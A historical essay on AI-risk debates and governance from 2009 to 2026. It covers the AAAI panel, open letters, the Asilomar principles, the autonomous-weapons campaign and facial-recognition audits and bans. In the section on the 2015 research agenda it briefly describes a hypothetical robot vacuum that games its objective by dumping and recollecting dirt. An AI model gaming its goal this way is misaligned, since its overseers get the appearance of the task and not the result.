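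In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs. Several members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Tom Dietterich and Peter Stone, took part in later disputes. After months of discussion by email and telephone, members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. Horvitz and Selman published an interim report that August (*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009).

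One of three subgroups examined the pace of AI and the fear of losing control. Its members reviewed earlier writing on an "intelligence explosion", the recursive self-improvement that Good had described in 1965. The panel as a whole was sceptical about both an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to more immediate problems. But David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup, believed it inevitable that intelligent machines would be able to design better versions of themselves, according to a newspaper article quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*.

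The panel also wanted research on how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some members asked for a better definition of an intelligence explosion, partly to find out how likely one was. This is hard to reconcile with the advice about the public, since the subgroup was ready to describe the probability as low before anyone had estimated it. Horvitz and Selman gave no figures and did not explain the panel's scepticism. They also traced the fears mainly to lay people, novelists and futurists, although Wiener and Good had been respected scientists.

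The second subgroup considered nearer-term problems. It recommended work on privacy, on smooth transfers of control between machines and people, and on programs that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainty. Its members imagined malicious software that would study individuals over a long period and then act against them in secret. They knew of no such case but wanted defensive research to begin before there was evidence of one. The panel therefore supported precautions against crime, though it saw little urgency in the argument about loss of control. The third subgroup asked who should be liable when an autonomous system does costly and unforeseen damage, and what happens when people deal with machines that only appear to have feelings.

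Horvitz and Selman had chosen Asilomar partly for its symbolism, and they hoped for a report as crisp as the biologists'. They said the meetings were otherwise different. The biologists had met during a moratorium, soon after a sudden advance, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that researchers found somewhat disappointing. By this reasoning, the case for calm would weaken considerably if AI began to progress faster.

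The final report had still not appeared when Horvitz and Selman reprinted the interim one in a 2012 book. In a comment printed with it, the AI researcher Itamar Arel said the panel's views reflected the disappointment of a field still waiting for its breakthrough. He warned that simply dismissing human-level machines might be a historic mistake, and mentioned deep learning as an example of new work inspired by the brain.

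### What changed by 2015

About five years after the panel, Selman recalled in the slides *Intelligence Explosion* that its members had seen no need for immediate action and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

Selman thought the main cause was that machines were beginning to see and hear, after more than 50 years of attempts. Researchers had long had methods for planning, searching and reasoning, but these relied on somebody describing the machine's surroundings to it. Even Stanley, a famous driverless car of 2005, had driven "blind". Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to these methods, and he expected the combination to transform the field.

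Much of the improvement came from deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power to work well. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted their success and that many researchers had moved away from them. Google, Facebook and Baidu were now investing on a scale unprecedented in the field.

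This removed the panel's main reason for calm and showed that leading specialists could miss a major advance only a few years away, though it did not prove that an intelligence explosion was likely. Selman still listed common sense as an unsolved problem. For example, if a large ball "crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam", a program might not know whether "it" meant the ball or the table, though language models now handle such sentences easily.

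### The research letter of 2015

The Future of Life Institute brought researchers together in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015 and released an open letter on 11 January. More than 70 scientists and safety researchers were among the first signers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. The institute's page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now shows 11,251 signatures.

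The signers included people who would later take nearly every side in the dispute. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, signed, as did the three co-founders of the AI company DeepMind. So did Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligent machines for years. At least eight members of the 2009 panel signed, including both chairs and Etzioni.

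The letter describes steady progress and huge potential benefits. Its requests are modest. It recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial while avoiding "potential pitfalls", and its plainest demand is that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". It does not mention extinction, regulation or any limit on development.

An attached research agenda gave the details. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the technical work into four parts:

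- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity asks whether those requirements are the right ones. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible might empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again.
- Security protects the system from people who try to manipulate it.
- Control lets people correct the system after it has started to operate.

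The vacuum cleaner illustrates the limit of proofs that Parnas pointed out in 1985. Russell and colleagues added that AI is harder to verify than ordinary software, because designers only partly know the surroundings in which a robot will work, and because a learning system changes.

For the long term, they argued that a chance of human-level AI can justify a modest amount of research if it is not negligible, even if human-level AI is not near or even probable, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of the time, called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction.

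The letter had its first result within days, when Musk gave $10 million on 15 January for research grants to carry out its proposals, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. The institute managed the money.

### The Asilomar principles of 2017

From 5 to 8 January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where more than 100 researchers and other specialists worked on a set of principles. Its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles, grouped under research, ethics and longer-term issues. According to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed them. The signatories included Hawking, Musk and Anthony Romero, head of the American Civil Liberties Union.

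Many of the principles concern familiar matters such as privacy, safety and the sharing of wealth, but others go well beyond the 2015 letter. Under these, developers should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and researchers should make no strong assumptions about an upper limit on what AI will be able to do. Systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could lead to rapid growth must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Eight years earlier, the AAAI panel had doubted that such a process would happen.

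But the principles include no way to enforce any of this. They do not specify which measures are strict enough, who would check them, or when a company must stop. Under the principle on catastrophic risk, planning for such risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact", so a person who expects almost no impact can sign it and do almost nothing. The principle on racing describes the problem illustrated by the payoff table but includes neither the inspections nor the fines that would change a laboratory's incentives.

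### The sceptics

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel who was now chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a conference in March 2016 that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). A year later he said that he saw no clear path to a sentient machine and that one might take hundreds or thousands of years. He complained that talk of evil robots was hiding a more serious problem, the loss of jobs to software (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). This was an early version of the argument made by present-harms critics, who want policy to address the damage AI does now before speculative catastrophes.

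Ng's comparison depends on there being plenty of warning, since overpopulation on Mars would build up visibly over generations. Researchers disagreed about whether AI would give that much warning, and deep learning had just surprised the field. The argument about catastrophe also does not require a sentient machine, because a system that competently pursues a badly chosen objective would be enough.

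In March 2016 Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had AAAI send its fellows a single question asking when "we" would achieve superintelligence. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that 80 of 193 fellows (41%) answered. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

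Etzioni asked AI experts when superintelligence would arrive. He treated any answer over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had never asked about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the risk, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Etzioni's figures could also have supported a different headline, since three quarters of his respondents expected superintelligence eventually.

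The survey is decent evidence that experienced researchers did not think superintelligence was imminent, though more than half of the fellows did not answer. It provides little evidence about danger. In his November 2016 response, Etzioni conceded none of the statistical points but agreed that news reports had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

The most thorough statement of the moderate position came from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project to assess the field periodically for a century. Horvitz's 2008–09 panel inspired the project, according to Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) dates its launch to December 2014. The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), examined eight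 areas of city life, including transport, health care, policing and work. Its 17 authors found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". They wanted governments to acquire technical expertise and to support research on fairness, security, privacy and the effects of AI on society.

Four of the 17, including Etzioni, had signed the 2015 letter. Their positions were consistent, because a threat that is not imminent can still be worth studying.

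### What governments did

The White House held workshops on AI in 2016 and published two reports that October. One was a plan for federally funded research. The other, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), dealt with policy. It concluded that practitioners must keep AI systems governable, understandable and consistent with human values, according to *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by EPIC, the privacy group that CPSR had helped to launch. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) noted that the administration was not pushing for broad regulation.

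Officials discussed the possibility that people might lose control of superintelligent machines, but decided that it "should have little impact on current policy". MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, reproduced the passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The officials reasoned that sensible policy for the next few years would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, because work on existing safety and security problems would also prepare the government for larger ones. That is persuasive if there is plenty of time. But if powerful systems arrive early, or if laws and inspection methods take many years to develop, the government would have had reason to start sooner.

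In August 2018 California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in a resolution that placed no duty on any company. A second measure, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), would again only have expressed support for them as "guiding values" for AI and public policy. By late August 2023 it had reached a committee of the second chamber.

### Why researchers could agree on research

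The low cost of research explains much of the agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe and that some measure would cut this chance by a tenth. The measure then lowers the probability by one in a thousand, so it is worth paying for if the catastrophe would cost more than a thousand times as much. A $10 million research programme is justified if the loss would exceed $10 billion. A pause that cost $100 billion in delayed benefits would need a loss of more than $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. For a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.01%, the research is still justified if the loss would exceed $1 trillion, but the pause would need a loss of more than $10,000 trillion. People who disagree widely about the danger can therefore support the same small research programme but disagree about a pause.

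The race argument also has little force against research, because a laboratory that pays for safety work while its rivals do not gives up only a little money and time. Signers also stood to gain grants and new problems to work on. Selman told his colleagues that safeguards would bring "many interesting research opportunities". The researchers who signed were asking for more research in their own field, so their signatures are weak evidence of how much they would sacrifice for safety.

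Selman saw another obstacle in the technology itself. The biologists of 1975 faced immediate risks from particular experiments, and they could contain those experiments or ban the worst. He thought AI researchers had no equivalent experiments to restrict, because the same techniques serve harmless and harmful ends. Face recognition already existed, and driverless cars and trading systems needed software that acts on its own. He thought it more promising to agree on safeguards, such as provable constraints on what a system may do or a second AI system that monitors the first. He did expect that the field could agree on one ban, against developing autonomous lethal drones.

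## The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2015 to 2026

Selman was right that AI researchers could agree to oppose one kind of weapon. On 28 July 2015, at the opening of a major AI conference, they published an open letter asking for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. They worried that small, cheap machines might work well enough for almost anyone to use.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each one. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a preset description and kills them. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones do not count, because people choose their targets. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a soldier decides whom it attacks.

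### Two letters and a pledge

The 2015 signers expected such weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades". They argued that once one major power pressed ahead, a global arms race would be almost inevitable. Autonomous weapons need none of the rare materials that make nuclear weapons hard to build, so armies could mass-produce them until they became "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reached terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signers wanted to ban a single application, "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", whereas Joy had wanted researchers to give up parts of whole fields.

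The researchers who signed also had a professional motive, since they feared that AI weapons would turn the public against AI and deprive society of its benefits. Stop Killer Robots (2015) published an early count of 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other signers. The researchers included Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Barbara Grosz, a former president of AAAI. The total has since reached 34,378.

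Two years later, founders of AI and robotics companies wrote to the diplomats who were about to discuss these weapons at the United Nations (UN). In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Musk and others warned of wars fought faster than people can comprehend. Fortune (2017), which counted 116 signers, noted that the press release called for an international ban, while the letter only implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter was the first joint position by companies in the field. Until then, only Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm, had formally called for a ban, according to the Future of Life Institute (2017).

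By July 2018 governments had still agreed on nothing, and the campaigners turned to commitments that researchers could make themselves. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted more than 160 organisations, including Google DeepMind, and 2,400 individuals. The individuals included Selman; Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research; and Lucy Suchman, a co-founder of CPSR.

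The pledge, like the physicists' 1985 promise to refuse SDI money, doesn't stop a government from hiring someone else. Nobody checks whether the signers keep their word. The signers admitted that a single group could start an arms race that the world lacks the technical tools and institutions to manage.

### Arkin's case for lawful machines

In 2013, two years before the open letter, Arkin argued in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that soldiers have committed atrocities in every age and that machines might commit fewer. He ran a robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the US Army helped fund his work.

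Arkin listed reasons why soldiers break the laws of war, including revenge, poor training, frustration and unclear orders. He argued that a robot would feel no anger and would not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it had identified the target. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person could. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, and Arkin cited as an example the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argued that if robots came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

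Arkin did not think any existing machine could do this. A robot would have to tell civilians from fighters and recognise when a wounded enemy is out of the battle, and he expected both problems to take a long time to solve. In his half of *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a debate in the *Communications of the ACM*, he proposed using such robots only for narrow tasks, such as clearing a room, in wars between states and alongside human soldiers. He supported a moratorium on developing and deploying them until research showed whether the benefits were real. He and the signers of the letter therefore agreed that nobody should field these weapons yet, but disagreed about whether to rule them out permanently.

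Some of the advantages he described do not require autonomy. The operator of a remotely piloted drone is not in danger and can also wait before firing. Even if robots make fewer mistakes per attack, civilians may be no safer if armies attack more often because their own soldiers are out of danger. If robots hit the wrong person half as often per attack as soldiers do but carry out three times as many attacks, wrongful deaths rise by half.

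Arkin's argument also depends on the army wanting to obey the law. A warlord who buys the same hardware can leave out the software that restrains it, and the signers of the 2015 letter were especially worried about such buyers. Even if a lawful robot soldier is possible, the spread of the technology could still do more harm than good.

### What a ban would have to cover

Two American air defence systems that have been in service for decades, Aegis and Patriot, can fire automatically at incoming threats. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) points out that in this mode they meet the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons. The countries that own them are therefore reluctant to ban all autonomous weapons. The organisers of the 2018 pledge tried to avoid the problem by exempting systems that only defend against other weapons, but a missile battery that shoots down an aircraft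 may kill its crew.

"Meaningful human control" is also hard to define. One officer may study a target for an hour, while another approves a computer's suggestions every few seconds. A person decides in both cases, but the second officer's approval is hardly more than a formality. In the 1980s, CPSR had worried about crews with no time to check a machine's advice.

Inspection is even harder. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that asks permission before it attacks can look exactly like one that does not, because the difference lies in software that its owner can change quickly. In the example of the two laboratories, an agreement to slow down lasted only if each could catch the other cheating soon enough. Arkin considered a ban "unenforceable even if enacted", and recalled that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. Governments could instead regulate how armies use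 the weapons and investigate after an attack, though the attacker would hold most of the evidence.

Military planners also have strong reasons to want autonomy. *Killer Instinct*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes wealthy states' interest in keeping a technological edge while exposing fewer of their own troops. An enemy can also jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone. A drone that can finish the attack by itself does not need the link, so each side's jamming gives the other a reason to remove the human operator.

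### Project Maven and Google's pledge

Google employees objected to military AI that fell well short of an autonomous weapon. Under Project Maven, a Pentagon pilot programme, the company was supplying AI to interpret drone video. Google insisted that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only", according to Global News. But software that picks out objects on the ground could also improve the targeting of drone strikes, The New York Times reported in *Google workers urge C.E.O. to pull out of Pentagon A.I. project*. In April 2018 more than 3,100 employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and promise that Google would never build warfare technology.

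*Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens of workers resigned in May. Google let the contract lapse. On 7 June Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone injure them (quoted in Data Center Dynamics, *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*).

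Google granted the employees' first request and part of the second. Casilli (2018) observed in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing* that the company would still work with the military. The words "principal purpose" also left room for software with many uses, such as video analysis. The protest did not stop Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors.

The pledge lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its principles with vaguer language that would allow work on weapons and surveillance, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", as quoted in Fortune's *Google's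 AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025).

This is the race argument, made by a man who had signed both open letters and the 2018 pledge. The company's removal of its promise did not by itself break his personal pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons. But it showed that a voluntary commitment does little to restrain a company once its leaders decide that the disadvantages of keeping it are too great.

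In April 2026 about 600 Google employees, from DeepMind and the cloud business, urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. They cited concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). About five times as many people had signed the Maven letter.

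In contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set such rules, and he declared the company a "supply chain risk". This essentially barred it from federal contracts, according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The dispute went to court, and many federal agencies continued to use Claude. On 6 June a presidential memorandum gave the government power to end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy. Anthropic was under pressure from its customer to accept work without conditions, unlike Google in 2018, whose staff had pressed it to turn work down.

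### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons and has 128 member states. Its members banned blinding lasers in 1995, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

In December 2016 the members agreed to begin formal talks, and 19 of them already wanted a ban. The new expert group's first meeting, planned for August 2017, did not take place because a few states had not paid their UN contributions. By April 2018, 26 countries supported some kind of ban, including China, which supported a ban on using the weapons but not on developing them.

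Later meetings also lost time to procedure. In November 2024, Russia held up a meeting by refusing to adopt the rules of procedure, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). The members' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

Frustrated governments took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for new consultations in New York, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against, according to AlgeriaTech. Such resolutions show how widespread the support is, but they cannot bind the states that vote against them.

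The Geneva experts finished their work in the early hours of 5 September 2026 with an agreed text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the experts' report "significantly watered down", but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules. On 21 November the convention's members agreed to keep talking until 2028 to develop international rules. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

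News reports differed in how they described this decision. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026) presented it as a step towards rules, while *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) treated it as a postponement after Russia had blocked formal negotiations. A shared aim of developing rules is progress after more than a decade of discussion, but the states that opposed a treaty in 2026 can still refuse one in 2028.

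### Weapons in use

Armies began deploying autonomous weapons while diplomats were still negotiating over them. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that forces now deploy such weapons in Ukraine. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) also reports their use in that war. In a joint statement before the November meeting, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross said that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway", according to PBS News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

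The number of attacks that happen without a human decision is much less certain, because an outsider who sees a drone strike a vehicle usually cannot tell whether an operator chose it. Reports have also linked military AI to serious civilian harm in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza. Those cases are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because AI that recommends targets to an officer falls outside the definition, but they are relevant to the worry that human approval can become a formality.

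In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the American forces' use of drones and robots. He thought the war in Ukraine showed the need to adapt quickly, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Musk, who had signed both letters and the pledge, will co-direct a related Pentagon project on the future of warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The command will also handle unmanned systems that people control, which fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

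The Pentagon planned to open the command a year after announcing it, while the diplomats took almost ten years to go from agreeing to hold formal talks to agreeing to develop rules. If the new talks last until late 2028, any rules will arrive about a year after the command starts work, and governments will still have to adopt them.

The 2015 signers were right that the weapons were years away rather than decades, and the arms race they wanted to prevent has begun. So far, reports from recent wars mostly concern use by states, not by the terrorists and warlords the signers also feared. Arkin was right that the weapons would be hard to stop, but armies are not introducing them in the careful, gradual way he recommended. The war in Ukraine has not tested his claim about civilians either. Testing it would require comparing human and machine decisions in similar conditions, and armies at war have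 little reason to release the records.

Governments can still restrict a weapon after armies have used it, as they did with poison gas after the First World War. They found it easier to give up gas because it had seldom decided a battle. Drones, by contrast, are becoming more useful to armies each year. A treaty would have little effect unless the countries that build the most advanced drones accepted it.

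## Facial recognition: measured harm and a partial halt, 2018 to 2026

Unlike autonomous weapons, which were still years away when the campaign against them began, facial recognition was already on sale and American police were using it. Researchers could therefore test the products and publish the errors. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, took up the subject after face-analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask, as she told Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019).

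### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that label a face as male or female. Two existing sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (80% and 86%), so a program could score well on them and still do badly on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by skin type because racial categories vary between countries and each covers many shades. A dermatologist made the final rating of each person on a six-point medical scale, and the study counted the lower three points as lighter and the upper three as darker.

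The table gives the percentage of each group that the programs misclassified in April and May 2017.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| **Face++** | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| **IBM** | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

IBM's program was 88% accurate overall, but it was wrong about more than a third of the darker-skinned women. These women made up 21% of the faces but at least 61% of each program's errors.

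Poor photographs might have explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were similar in resolution and included both light and dark faces. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else. They did not conclude that skin colour alone was the cause, since darker skin may be associated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data. They also left open whether programs that identify people had the same problem.

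### The follow-up audit and Amazon's reply

Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap between the best and worst classified groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Two companies not in the first audit did worse. Amazon's program, Rekognition, misclassified 31.4% of darker women, and the program from Kairos, a small specialist firm, misclassified 22.5%. Neither made any mistakes on lighter men. This suggests that publicly naming companies made them fix the problem, although nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

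Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the researchers had tested the wrong task. They had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, whereas police use facial recognition, which matches pictures of the same person. Wood also objected that they had used an outdated version and had not disclosed their confidence setting. Rekognition gives each result a confidence score, and Amazon advised police to use only results scoring 99% or more. In Amazon's own tests, gender classification worked about equally well for six ethnic groups, and a search for parliamentarians' faces among a million others produced no false matches at the 99% setting.

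The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also criticised the audit for ignoring confidence levels. Its *Note to Press* (2019) cited IBM's own version of the test, which found an error rate of 3.46% where the auditors had found 16.97%. But IBM had counted only the cases in which its program was at least 99% confident, which is a fair measure only if customers also discard less confident results. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Amazon's Rekognition, said "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold", according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later said that it treated matches only as leads. Buolamwini also pointed out that Amazon had not described the images in its own test, and that customers might still be running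 older versions of the software.

Amazon's objection that the tests covered gender classification rather than face recognition was stronger. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found that photographs in which software misclassified a person's gender were less likely than others to produce a false match with a stranger, though more likely to fail to match the same person. False matches are the errors that can lead to an innocent person's arrest. But direct tests of recognition showed a similar bias. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published results for 189 algorithms, not including Rekognition, which Amazon had not submitted. In comparisons of two photographs, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones.

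Such differences matter more when police search a large database. The Oregon sheriff's office had about 350,000 mug shots, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). If a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, a search of that database will return 3.5 innocent people on average, or 35 if the rate is ten times higher for the suspect's group. An analyst at the office said the software's bias did not affect any action because a human made the final decision, but that human chooses among people the software picked because they look like the suspect.

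### The researchers' letter and the case for a moratorium

On 3 April 2019, 26 AI researchers published a letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police until there were laws and safeguards against misuse. They warned of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's answer more than it deserves. The signers included Gebru, who had moved to Google; Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award; and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business, according to VentureBeat. Computerworld later reported about 45 signers in *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*.

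The request was much narrower than Bill Joy's in 2000 because it concerned one product and one kind of customer. In Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*, Anandkumar said she wanted regulation that "doesn't stop us pushing research forward". Amazon supported a law requiring human review and the 99% setting in police work, but argued that "new technology should not be banned or condemned because of its potential misuse" (quoted in ITPro's *Amazon outlines regulatory framework for facial recognition*). Thierer had also argued that new technology should be allowed by default.

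In May 2019 Buolamwini asked Congress to halt police adoption of facial recognition until it had created rules for the technology. She cited South Wales, where 91% of the police system's matches were wrong. She also argued that governments could abuse even an accurate system to track people. That argument would still hold if the technology improved, whereas the 1980s case against military computing had depended heavily on the machines not working. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned the House Oversight Committee that weak accuracy standards could become "checkbox certification" for harmful products.

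Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that their own method, auditing facial recognition systems, can harm the people it is meant to protect. A company can reduce the bias an audit finds by collecting more images of dark-skinned faces, for example, and IBM had assembled a more diverse collection from Flickr photographs without asking the people in them.

### City bans

On 14 May 2019, San Francisco's supervisors voted to make it the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Their ordinance said that the technology's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". The audits were one cause of the ban. Another was a review of the city's surveillance, which began after a licence-plate reader's error led to the false arrest of Denise Green, according to Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools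 for Its Police and Other City Departments*.

The influence of the research is clearer in Boston, where the council voted unanimously on 24 June 2020 for a ban. The ordinance, printed in Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020), cites the technology's lower accuracy on African American and Asian American faces. Anyone can sue over a violation, and the city must pay the legal fees of those who win. The pledges against autonomous weapons had no such enforcement mechanism. But the ban changed little for the police, who told the council they did not use facial recognition and considered it unreliable. They may still use a match in a criminal case if another agency produced it without being asked.

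### The withdrawals of June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police violence spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

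Some companies gave up more than others. IBM continued to support existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Microsoft won’t sell face recognition software to police* (2020) noted that Microsoft had no American police customers to lose. Amazon made the largest concession because it reversed a policy it had long defended.

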